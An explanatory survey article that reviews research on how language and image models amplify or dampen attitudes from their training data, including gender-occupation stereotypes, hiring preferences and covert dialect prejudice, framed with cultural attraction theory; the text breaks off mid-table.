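# Which attitudes in human text are amplified or dampened in trained models

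## How attitudes pass from human text into a model

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers build it by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it predicts human writing well. This writing, the training corpus, includes web pages, books, news stories and forum threads. It contains attitudes as well as facts and grammar. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable stance that a text expresses toward a person, group, policy, act or idea.

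Trained models express attitudes in different proportions from the text they were trained on. Some attitudes appear at roughly the same rate as in the text, and some are exaggerated. Others disappear from what a model states openly but still influence its decisions, or disappear altogether. Machine-learning researchers have measured many of these shifts. Work in an older field, cultural evolution, can help explain them, because researchers there have studied for decades why stories, beliefs and customs change as people pass them on.

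The corpus share of an attitude is the proportion of relevant training texts that express it. A model amplifies an attitude if it expresses it more often or more strongly than the source it is compared with, and dampens it if it expresses it less often or less strongly. The same model can do both, depending on the source. Suppose 60% of the training texts about a policy favour it, 45% of people in a national survey favour it, and a model favours it in 52% of its answers. The model has dampened the attitude relative to its corpus and amplified it relative to the public. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* that models amplify bias rather than merely reflect it, relative to both the training data and the people who wrote it. These are separate claims, and the work they cite on classic psychology tasks compares models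 with human data, which leaves open whether the text was already more extreme than the participants.

### Training and sampling

Training starts with pretraining. The developer splits the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives the model a stretch of text. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that did. Trillions of these adjustments produce a base model, which continues documents of any kind and has no special tendency to be helpful or polite.

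Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer writes or collects example answers and the model learns to imitate them. This training still uses next-token prediction, but on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts. In preference optimisation, people (or another model trained to predict people's judgments) compare answers. Training then makes the preferred answers more likely, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the earlier model. The best-known methods of preference optimisation are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

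The finished model still produces only probabilities. Sampling turns them into text. A separate rule picks one token and appends it, and the model then computes the next set of probabilities.

### Why perfect prediction would keep the proportions

Pretraining on its own gives no reason to expect amplification. Say that many texts in the corpus reach the words "nuclear power is", and that 60% of them go on with "good" and 40% with "bad". Let q be the probability the model gives to "good". The penalty for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that followed, so the average penalty is

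−[0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q)].

Suppose 60% of the continuations of a passage express one attitude and 40% express another, and a model gives the first a probability of q. Its average training loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is smallest when 0.6/q = 0.4/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6 and a loss of about 0.67. If the model exaggerated the majority to 90%, the loss would be about 0.98, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. The same argument holds at every point in every text, so a model that fully minimized the loss would write whole documents that express attitudes in the same proportions as its corpus.

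A model that fit its training data perfectly would reproduce the proportions of attitudes in the corpus as it stands after the developer has filtered it, removed duplicates and repeated trusted sources. Those proportions also depend on context. Given an opening that sounds like an investors' newsletter, the model would reproduce the split of attitudes among investors' newsletters, even if the split differs in other texts. No model fits its data perfectly, however. Where the corpus has few examples of a context, the model has to generalise from similar ones, and the training objective doesn't guarantee that it will do so without favouring some attitudes over others.

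Even when a model's probabilities exactly match the proportions of views in its training text, sampling can change those proportions in its answers. Most systems have a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 every probability is squared, so a 60/40 split between two views becomes 0.36 against 0.16, or about 69/31 after rescaling. In the limit as T approaches zero, the system always picks the most likely answer, so the view expressed in 40% of the texts never appears.

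| Model's probabilities (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | Likeliest answer always |
|---|---|---|
| 60 / 40 | 69 / 31 | 100 / 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 99 / 1 | 100 / 0 |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 60 / 38 / 2 | 100 / 0 / 0 |

These figures are exact only if a single token determines the stance. In a longer answer, the rule applies again at each token, and the total shift depends on how the stance is spread over the words. Low temperature still typically favours whatever is already common, regardless of content, and small minorities shrink the most proportionally.

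### The views a model can describe and the answers it gives

There are three separate quantities: a view's share of the corpus, the model's answers to an opinion question, and the percentages it gives when asked how many people hold each view. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) calls the answer probabilities the "behavior distribution" and the stated percentages the "knowledge distribution".

The probabilities a model assigns to answers often disagree with the distribution it gives when asked to write one out. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested this with a biased coin. The token probabilities that models gave to heads and tails were far from the coin's true bias, while the percentages they stated, and the sequences of 30 flips they wrote in a single response, were much closer. Earlier work on survey questions had found that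 models concentrated their answer probabilities on one or two options where human answers were more spread out, especially models trained with RLHF.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) put 100 survey questions to models in two ways. In the sampled version, the model answered each question many times, each time in the role of a different invented person. In the described version, it stated the whole distribution of answers once. The described distributions were 0.22 away from the Pew Research Center's poll results, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The invented people may not have resembled Pew's respondents, but even with personas matched to those respondents, the described distributions were closer to Pew's results than the sampled ones by 0.27.

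Training seems to strongly affect whether a model is better at describing a population or simulating it. On the nine distributional tasks of *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models described a population more accurately than they simulated it, but models built to predict human behaviour tended to show the reverse. One of them, Centaur-70B, came second at simulating and last at describing.

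So the absence of an attitude from a model's answers does not show that training erased it. The distribution of opinion that a model describes is also not reliable evidence of the distribution in its training text. The model may have learned a poll's result from an article about the poll, rather than from how often each stance appears in that text. A model's stated percentages can also match a survey by coincidence. *Speak vs. Know* reports that the percentages stated by one open model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, matched Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions in the World Values Survey. They matched because Mongolian opinion happens to be spread almost evenly over the options.

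### Three kinds of transmission

Everything so far concerns text passing into weights. This happens once per model, though in stages.

A model can also retell a story repeatedly, with each version used as the next input. Its weights stay fixed, so any steady change in the story comes from the model's existing tendencies, the instructions and the sampling rule. Researchers borrowed this design, called a transmission chain, from experiments with people.

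In the remaining kind, the output of one model becomes training text for the next, so the weights change with every round. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) distinguish this from the chains of fixed models they study in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. The distinction matters because retraining adds a new finite sample of text at each generation and can lose rare content for that reason alone. Outside the laboratory the kinds mix, because people read model output, write under its influence and post the result, which the next web crawl collects. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which AI mediates the creation, transmission and selection of culture together, and leaves open how that would affect cultural diversity.

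### Cultural attraction theory

The French cognitive scientist Dan Sperber asked why folktales survive retelling, when each teller's small changes should add up until nothing recognisable remains. He thinks that people mostly reconstruct a tale rather than copy it, combining what they heard with what they know and care about. The tale stays stable because different people's reconstructions are biased in the same direction.

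Sperber (2011), in *Cultural Attractors*, illustrates selection and attraction with Little Red Riding Hood. A version that ends with the wolf eating the child would be easier to remember. But he guesses that someone who had heard only that version would either not bother to retell it (selection) or add a happy ending (attraction). An attractor is the form toward which such changes tend from many starting points.

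Copying and reconstruction differ most clearly in what happens to mistakes. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, imagine a lecturer who misspells a word on the board. Under pure copying, every later copy would preserve the error. A real student writes the correct spelling in her notes, often without noticing, so her notes preserve the word better even though they copy the board less accurately.

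An unreliable process can still copy some ideas accurately. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, illustrates this with a faulty photocopier that makes every copy darker than its original. If each copy is fed back in, the page eventually turns entirely black, and from then on the machine makes perfect copies. Someone who saw only these copies would conclude that the machine worked. Similarly, the same memory that keeps one legend intact for centuries will badly distort another that does not suit it. An attitude that appears in a language model at exactly its corpus share may therefore have passed through a faithful process, or it may already have been at an attractor, a state that the process moves ideas toward and then leaves unchanged.

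In *Culture without copying or selection*, Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues (2021) used a simulation to check that a culture can become stable without either process. They placed 100 items at random in a square and replaced them all at every step. Each new item took a randomly chosen old item as input and appeared at a different position, usually closer to the centre. The population settled into a stable cluster even though no item was copied exactly and all were equally likely to serve as input.

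*What are cultural attractors?* (Buskell, 2017) identifies four meanings of the term: a tendency of individuals to change what they receive in a patterned way, a tendency of variants to cluster around a point, a tendency of a variant to become more frequent, and an equilibrium at which the whole population settles. These coincide if attraction is the only force at work, but can differ if it is not. Buskell also stresses Sperber's point, which users of the term forget, that an attractor is a statistical pattern and does not cause anything. The theory calls the causes factors of attraction, and Buskell sorts them into the way people reconstruct what they learn, their motives for using or spreading a variant, and their surroundings, such as whether there is clay for making tablets. His example of a motive, from Morin, is the Manchu haircut, which spread through China because the Qing dynasty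 made it compulsory on pain of death.

### The dispute over selection

Researchers in the rival tradition, which is founded on mathematical models from population genetics, attribute cultural change mainly to selection. In their view, variants are passed on fairly intact, and some become common because people choose or copy them more often. In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) accepted nearly all of Sperber's premises and argued that selection would still prevail.

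In the model, each person's view of the moon is a number x between 0 and 1. A person at 0 sees the moon as a being with moods and aims, a person at 1 sees it as a big rock, and the views in between are hard to keep in mind. A learner picks someone to learn from and infers that person's view, but the inference shifts toward 0 if x is below a threshold and toward 1 if it is above. This shift is called attraction, and it is strong in the simulation, where each act of learning halves the distance to 0 or 1. Selection is weak. A person's chance of being picked is proportional to 1 + sx, with s = 0.05, so someone at 1 is 5% more likely to be picked than someone at 0.

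Within a few steps the mixed views are gone. All that is left to ask is what fraction p of people sits at 1, and this follows

Δp = p(w₁ − w̄)/w̄,

where w₁ is the rock-believers' chance of being picked and w̄ the average chance. This is the standard equation for selection among discrete variants. The odds in favour of the rock view grow by 5% a step, so from a start of 40% it passes 99% after roughly a hundred steps. Strong attraction has fixed what the candidates are, and a feeble selective edge has picked the winner.

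Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, replied that the result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In Henrich and Boyd's equations, a learner below the threshold always moves toward 0. If attraction only makes some changes more likely than others, learners sometimes move away from an attractor, and the outcome depends on both attraction and whom people prefer to learn from. Their example was smoking between zero and thirty cigarettes a day. As Buskell recounts it, attraction is strongest at five and twenty-five, while learners prefer to learn from people who smoke ten. Behaviour clusters around five and twenty-five if learners have no such preference, and around ten if the preference is strong. If the preference is moderate, clusters form at ten and near the two attractors.

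Claidière and Sperber also objected that Henrich and Boyd had placed the view favoured by selection exactly at an attractor. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) explain that if a society instead prized some mixed theory of the moon, the population would end up at whichever attractor draws in people who hold that theory, and nobody would hold the prized view. They find Claidière and Sperber's reply more convincing than the original argument, but think that models alone cannot settle how much selection and attraction each matter in real life, which seems right. The one experiment they know of that compared the two directly, by Eriksson and Coultas, used stories with more and less disgusting content. When people retold the stories from memory, disgusting details survived better. When people could only choose which stories to read and pass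 on unaltered, disgusting content had an even larger advantage, and the mild material disappeared completely.

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber later tried to resolve the dispute by treating selection as a special case of attraction. Their example is the word "data", which English speakers pronounce "dar-ta" or "day-ta". In the example, each utterance of either form prompts five more of the same form, so neither has an advantage in copying itself. But each "dar-ta" also prompts four utterances of "day-ta", which fits English sound patterns better, while each "day-ta" prompts only 0.1 of "dar-ta". The mix settles at 86% "day-ta", which shows that a form can become more common without an advantage in copying itself. Acerbi and Mesoudi object that this broad usage makes attraction mean any directional change at all. They reserve the word for changes made to an item during transmission.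 That narrow sense is worth using for language models because a claim of attraction can then turn out to be false.

### Attraction, selection and drift in a trained model

Chance is a third candidate explanation for a shift in an attitude. *Stochasticity in cultural evolution* traces the concepts of cultural selection and cultural drift (the role of chance) to work by Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman in 1981.

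Attraction means that the process rewrites its input in a consistent direction. The output then moves toward the same form from different starting points, including inputs in which most of the text expressed the opposite attitude. Selection means that the attitudes stay the same but their frequencies change, because something such as a corpus filter, a rater or a reward favors some over others. Selection requires variety in the input, and the shift should appear at the training stage where the selection happens, in the direction it favors. Low-temperature sampling also belongs under selection, because it resembles what researchers of culture call conformity, a preference for whatever most people do. Acerbi and Mesoudi count conformity as selection-like.

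Drift is random, so its effect on an attitude should vary when the process is repeated with a fresh sample. If 60% of all possible texts favour a policy, a random sample of 100 will typically be off by about five percentage points, and a sample of a million by about a twentieth of a point. Drift is therefore a poor explanation for changes in a common attitude during pretraining, but a plausible one for changes in a rare attitude or after fine-tuning on a small dataset. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) shows how repeated runs can test for drift, using grammar rather than attitudes. In five runs, each passing through ten generations of models trained on model output, the divergence between runs fell from 0.042 to 0.019, whereas drift would have increased it.

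The analogy with human imitation is loose in several places. People each choose someone to imitate, whereas a single set of weights is trained on text from millions of writers at once. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026), which is about how languages change, treats models as "distributional mediators" that alter which variants people meet, rather than as extra speakers. People also copy mostly as a means to something else, such as cooking a decent meal, but pretraining rewards only matching the text. Post-training is closer to the Qing edict, because a company decides in advance which attitudes should prevail.

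Whether a change counts as selection or attraction can also depend on the unit being considered. Acerbi and Mesoudi give the example of a person who learns two of somebody's three ideas. The individual ideas have been selected, but the outlook as a whole has been transformed. Likewise, if preference optimisation makes a model drop the harsh half of a mixed opinion, it selects among sentences and transforms the opinion.

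The word "attractor" needs the most care, because text enters a model's weights only once. A single step can show a patterned change, but clustering and equilibrium appear only over repeated rounds. Some researchers interpret the end point of a chain of such rounds as the model's "prior", the expectation it brings to any text. Perez and colleagues do not, because they think it may be a mistake to assume that models have priors in the way people do.

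## Stereotypes about gender and occupation

The first measurements of "bias amplification" came from software that labels photographs. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, worked with imSitu, a collection of web images with labels for the activity in each picture and for who performs it. They kept 212 activities that involve people, which left about 60,000 images. For each activity they computed a bias score, the number of images that pair it with one gender divided by the number that pair it with either. For women and cooking, with c standing for a count, this is

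b(cooking, woman) = c(cooking, woman) / [c(cooking, woman) + c(cooking, man)].

Men were 33% of the cooks in the training images, so the score for women was 0.67. The researchers trained a model on these images and had it label others from the same collection. In the model's labels, men were 16% of the cooks, so the score for women rose to 0.84.

The majority gender's share grew by 0.05 on average across all activities, and by 0.072 where one gender already had more than 70%. The effect varied a lot between activities, and only 46% of them showed any amplification. Associating women with cooking is not in itself a favourable or unfavourable attitude toward them. Later studies of hiring and pay come closer to measuring attitudes, but their idea of amplification is based on this work on images.

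### Why an unsure classifier exaggerates the majority

Suppose a model correctly recognises cooking in 100 images, 67 of women and 33 of men. In half of each group, the cook is clearly visible and the model gets the gender right. The other half show only a pair of hands over a pan, with nothing to indicate whether the cook is a man or a woman.

A well-trained model correctly gives each unclear image a 67% probability of showing a woman, but it has to output one label. If it labelled a random 67% of the unclear images "woman" and the rest "man", it would be correct about 56% of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). Labelling them all "woman" is correct 67% of the time, so accuracy favours doing that. The final labels then show 83.5 women and 16.5 men per 100 images, which is very close to the real result for cooking, although Zhao and colleagues did not measure how many of their images were unclear.

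Partial evidence leads to the same outcome. Based on the activity alone, the odds that a cook is a woman are about 2 to 1. If the person's visible details are 1.5 times as common among male cooks, the odds are still about 1.35 to 1 for a woman, and the model predicts "woman". A larger majority can override stronger evidence, which fits the greater amplification in the most skewed activities.

As with a language model that always picks the likeliest token, the exaggeration appears only when the system turns accurate probabilities into single answers.

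Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found good evidence for this explanation in Zhao and colleagues' second dataset, which covers 66 kinds of everyday object. The model labelled 75.6% of people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. When they moved the cut-off for answering "man" so that the model's overall share of men matched the data, average amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own remedy, which pushes the labels for each object back toward the training ratios, reduced it only to 0.021.

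### Which way the bias runs, and when it appears

Wang and Russakovsky also showed that the original score can show a decrease in bias when bias has increased. The object dataset has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the score classifies ovens as a male object, even though ovens are less common in pictures of men than in pictures of women. The model linked ovens more strongly with women, and the score counted this as a reduction in bias.

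Their replacement takes the overall share of each gender into account and separates two kinds of error. A model may predict an object because of the person's gender, or predict the person's gender because of the object. For example, men were 70% of the people pictured with keyboards but 83% in the model's labels, even though the model detected keyboards too rarely in pictures of men. The increase came from its guesses about gender, since it labelled 78% of the people actually pictured with keyboards as men.

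When the researchers masked the people in the images, the model relied more on the surroundings, and amplification from object to gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built a task in which they could set the bias. They randomly split the classes of a standard image collection into "positive" and "negative", and inverted the colours of some images. Inversion stood in for gender, and was easy to see but unrelated to what the picture showed. In one experiment they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones.

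Early in training, the network amplified this link strongly, because inversion was the quickest clue to the right label. Amplification declined as the network learned to recognise the objects. The researchers then made inversion the label and the object the irrelevant clue, and the network dampened the link early in training. In another test, they blended two pictures, one that determined the label and one that only correlated with it. Dampening turned into amplification as the correlated picture became more visible than the other.

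A model tends to exaggerate a stereotype when the stereotyped trait is easier to recognize than what it has to predict. In Hall and colleagues' experiments, more training data also reduced the effect beyond a certain point. This suggests that a large language model should exaggerate less about nurses, who appear often in its training data, than about people in rarer jobs. But Hall and colleagues studied only images with two labels, and they say that language models need separate study.

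### Comparing a model with the right part of its data

Some reported amplification comes from comparing a model with the wrong part of its training data. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared images generated by Stable Diffusion with the captioned web images it was trained on. Women appeared in 25% of the training images with "engineer" in the caption, and in 10% of the images generated from requests for the face of an engineer.

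People mention gender in a caption mostly when it is unexpected. For example, captions stated the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The prompts used to generate images left gender out, so the fair comparison is with images whose captions also leave it out. In those images, 10% of engineers were women, the same share as in the generated images.

They repeated the comparison across 62 occupations and four prompts, and measured amplification as the increase in distance from an even split between men and women.

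| Training captions used in the comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only those that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Only those worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions together | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves serve as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the amplification, because more than half the captions state a gender and the model followed such instructions 98% of the time. With only the captions that leave gender out, amplification was 2.05 points. The remaining amplification also depends on the wording. Under both restrictions, it was 1.1 points for "a photo of the face of" a worker and 8.7 points for "a portrait photo of" one.

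About two-thirds of the original effect, and perhaps more, therefore disappears with better matching. A user who asks for an engineer still gets a man nine times in ten, but the model has mostly reproduced the proportions of one context, as a good predictor should, and exaggerated them only slightly. It also starts each image from random noise, so unlike the photo classifier, it does not have to give the majority answer every time.

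### Stereotypes in text models

In *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023) gave four language models of that year sentences such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late" and asked who was late, which could be either person. The researchers wrote 15 sentences and made four versions of each by swapping the two jobs and the pronoun. A model that always chose the subject of the sentence, or always the nurse, would give the same answer for either pronoun, so only an assumption about gender would make the answer change with the pronoun.

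Kotek and colleagues found that the models were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female job when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male job when it was "he". Only 5% of responses mentioned that the pronoun was ambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models exaggerate the stereotype compared with both official job statistics and people's ratings of how male or female each job seems.

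They did not compare the models with their training text, though. The test also requires a single answer, and the models gave the same one on all three attempts 90% of the time. A moderate lean in a model's probabilities could produce ratios this large, for the same reason that a 67% majority of cooks became 84%.

The choice of comparison can reverse the result. Wang and Russakovsky had a small language model, FitBERT, fill in pronouns in sentences about occupations, then compared the same answers with three baselines. Amplification was 0.137 against an even split between "he" and "she", and 0.037 against Wikipedia, which is part of the model's training text. It was −0.125 against the US workforce, where the negative value means dampening.

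*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of a large model with its training text. The researchers studied OLMo 7B, whose full training corpus is public. For each of 220 occupations, they took 100,000 documents and counted male and female words in sentences that mention the job. Female words outnumbered male words for only 28 occupations. They then collected over three million continuations of prompts like "On a typical day, the [occupation] ...". The base model followed the corpus closely but mentioned women slightly less often. The sampling settings made little difference. Seshadri and colleagues' objection applies here too. Ordinary sentences about plumbers differ from the researchers' prompts, and this difference may account for some of the small gap.

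*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (Soetan, 2026) reports that a model's associations often run opposite to those in its corpus. The audit examined race and gender in hospital notes, not jobs, using ClinicalBERT, a small model that fills in missing words. Soetan inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from the notes and recorded how the probability of words like "refused" changed relative to white men. Of 32 statistically significant changes, 21 (65.6%) went in the opposite direction from the corpus. For example, "refused" is about twice as common in notes on Black patients as in notes on white patients, yet the model gave it a lower probability for Black women.

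Soetan counts these reversals as amplification, although most of them would count as the opposite under Zhao and colleagues' measure. The evidence for them is also weak. Every word frequency for Asian patients is a multiple of 4.76 per 10,000, the frequency a single occurrence would give in a sample of about 2,100 words. Five of the contradictions rest on differences of less than a quarter of an occurrence per 10,000 words. The tables list 17 significant findings, not 32. ClinicalBERT's developers also started from BERT, a model trained on general text such as Wikipedia, so an association missing from the notes may have come from that text.

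### More women, in the same order of jobs

Post-training has a clearer effect. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to begin a story about a worker and give the character's full name. The researchers ran this prompt 75 times for each of 106 occupations and inferred gender from the names. Women typically made up 65% to more than 80% of the characters. They made up at least 80% in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

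The models made nearly every job more female but kept the stereotyped order of jobs. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most male to most female for each model and compared the result with other rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Every model's ranking was closer to people's ratings of how male or female each job seems than to the real workforce. GPT-4o mini, for example, scored 0.67 against the ratings and 0.59 against the workforce.

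The same prompt gave 82% male characters in GPT-2 XL, which was released before such post-training was common. Marin-Llobet and colleagues write that most biases have persisted in later models and have often grown worse. In these stories, the ranking of jobs by gender persisted, but the overall majority changed from male to female. GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text, so the comparison cannot show that post-training caused the change.

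Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) could test this more directly in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, because OLMo 3's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of training. They asked each copy to write about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the workers' gender. After supervised fine-tuning, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those of the base model. They rose to 2.77 times after preference optimisation and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For a job that the base model split evenly, women would make up 70%, 73% and 76% of characters after these three stages. Carpenters and mechanics were still overwhelmingly male.

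The jump at SFT is large, but some of it may come from a change in prompt, because the base model was given a first-person description to continue. The later stages all used the same prompt, but their margins of error overlap heavily. In a preliminary check, the base model already wrote about a higher share of women than the US workforce has in nearly all of the 84 occupations, and post-training cannot explain that overrepresentation.

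Simple selection is an unlikely explanation for the shift at SFT, because the example answers do not contain many more women than men. Female words are only 7.7% more common than male ones in the SFT data, and most mentions of the 15 jobs are male. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers may have overcorrected for an old imbalance, but they have no direct evidence of this. Alternatively, SFT may make the model write in a different genre, such as polished short fiction, in which women are more often the main character, though Gadhia and colleagues did not test this. That would be a change of context like the one Seshadri and colleagues found in captions.

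Gadhia and colleagues also measured "regard", which is closer to an attitude and scores how favourably a text portrays a person's social standing. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model portrayed women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.20 standard deviations. Post-training lowered regard for both genders, but less for women. Regard varied far more by job than by gender, with teachers scoring 2.15 standard deviations above mechanics.

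In other studies too, tuning changed the overall level more easily than the order. Thaler and colleagues found that the tuned versions of OLMo 7B mentioned women more often but kept the stereotypes. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) reports that instruction tuning raised the level of expertise in models' answers without much changing the order of demographic groups. By contrast, *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses* (2025) reports that tuned Llama models spread men and women more evenly over occupations than the base models did when recommending jobs, although the base models produced about a tenth as many recommendations to compare.

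Tuning can also have the opposite effect. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tracked gender signals inside Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that takes images and text. For images of stereotypically female jobs, the female signal faded before it reached the output in both the base and tuned models, and it faded more in the tuned one. When the model received only the name of the job, the female signal grew stronger.

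### Favouring women in hiring tests

In hiring tests, researchers typically give a model comparable applications that differ in the candidate's gender. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes two large tests of this kind. The first, JobFair, used real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, with identities removed. Seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, and the bias barely changed when the researchers altered the content of the résumés. In the second, David Rozado tested 22 models on 70 professions and found that nearly all the models preferred women.

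The preference is common but not universal. In *FAIRE* (2025), models ranked male and female versions of résumés, with 1 as the best rank. GPT-4o-mini gave women an average rank of 1.25 and men 1.75, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave women 1.89 and men 1.11. Both models are now well out of date, but they show that companies training on broadly similar web text can produce models with opposite preferences, so the corpus alone is unlikely to be the explanation.

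Models can also favor women in hiring while showing an older bias toward paying them less. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated female candidates as more qualified than otherwise identical men, and some were up to three times more likely to hire them. Models also recommended lower pay for women, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar they recommended for a man.

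## Prejudice against speakers of minority dialects

A model can be prejudiced against the way a person writes, even when the prompt mentions no group. Hiring tests, by contrast, usually state a candidate's gender or signal it with a name, which a model trained to avoid sexism can react to. A model's overt attitudes are those it expresses when asked about a named group. Its covert attitudes show up only in its judgments of people whose group the prompt doesn't mention. Several models have opposite overt and covert attitudes toward African Americans.

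### One message in two dialects

Sociolinguists measure attitudes to speech with the matched-guise technique, in which listeners hear recordings in two languages or dialects and rate the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted it for language models in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation replaces "I be" with "I am".

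The researchers put each version into prompts such as "a person who says ... tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. The score for an adjective x is the average, over all pairs, of

log [P(x | dialect version) / P(x | standard version)].

If "lazy" had a probability of 0.3% after the dialect version and 0.2% after the standard one, that pair would contribute log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive average means the model links the word more strongly with the dialect.

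The researchers tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that the older models linked most strongly with African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". When matching speakers to jobs, the models linked the dialect with cooks, soldiers and guards, and with entertainers such as singers and comedians. They linked Standard English with psychologists, professors and economists.

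Models judged hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. They chose conviction in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues also tested texts with random errors and texts in other dialects, such as Appalachian English, to see whether a general bias against unusual spelling or against any dialect could explain the results. Neither bias could adequately explain the stereotypes. Single features of African American English, such as "finna" for the immediate future, were enough to evoke them.

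### Stereotypes from 1933

Psychologists have recorded American stereotypes since 1933 in the Princeton Trilogy studies. Participants choose from a list the five adjectives that best describe a named ethnic group. Their choices for African Americans have become more favourable over the decades. The models' covert stereotypes were closest to the 1933 answers, but even more negative. Their overt stereotypes were closest to the 2012 answers, and those of GPT-4 and some other models were more positive than any recorded from people.

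The claim that models are more prejudiced than people were in 1933 needs care, because the participants answered an open question about a named group, while the models reacted to a dialect. People also judge the dialect harshly when nobody mentions race. In an earlier experiment that Hofmann and colleagues describe, listeners found a Black speaker's alibi less trustworthy when he used African American English. Nobody has tested people and models with the same tweets and adjectives, or counted how often the training text expresses contempt for the dialect. The evidence that each model's overt and covert attitudes differ is much stronger than the evidence that models amplify human prejudice.

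Larger models understood the dialect better and showed less overt prejudice, but more covert prejudice. The researchers compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to study the effect of human feedback, which only GPT-3.5 was trained with. They scored the favourability of each model's top adjectives from −2 to 2.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overt stereotypes | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Covert stereotypes | −1.15 | −1.03 |

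The gap between overt and covert stereotypes widened from about 1.4 points to 2.1, entirely because the overt stereotypes became more favorable. Hofmann and colleagues write that models trained with feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but the increase in this comparison was well within what chance could produce.

### Models that pass direct tests

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar contrast without using dialect. Asked questions such as which of two people had not worked hard enough, with too little information to tell, GPT-4 correctly declined to choose 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it a test modelled on the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words. Models have no comparable reaction times, so they had to write one of two group words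 after each item in a list. For "black" and "white", with N standing for a count, the score is

N(black, negative) / N(black, all) + N(white, positive) / N(white, all) − 1.

The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association. In one typical answer, GPT-4 put "white" after all eight pleasant words and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, which scores 1. Across eight models, the average score leaned toward the stereotype for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested, which covered gender, religion and health as well as race. Larger models tended to score higher.

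### Straattaal in people and models

More recent evidence comes from the Netherlands. Straattaal ("street language") arose in Dutch cities among young people from migrant families, and mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. "Doekoe", for example, means money. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested 83 native Dutch speakers and seven models.

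The human participants first took a standard Implicit Association Test, sorting words and first names with two keys. They were faster when Straattaal words shared a key with names like Mohamed and Samira than when they shared one with names like Thomas and Laura. The average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, which indicates a strong association. The participants then rated Straattaal and standard Dutch separately on 100-point sliders, for example from "negative" to "positive".

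The models did the same rating task. They also took a version of Bai and colleagues' word test, assigning 75 Straattaal words and their standard equivalents to one of two names. Another 40 people later took a shorter version of that test.

| | Word test (−1 to 1) | Straattaal linked more with migration (points) | Straattaal rated more negatively (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 45 | 44 |
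| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 | 50 | 6 |
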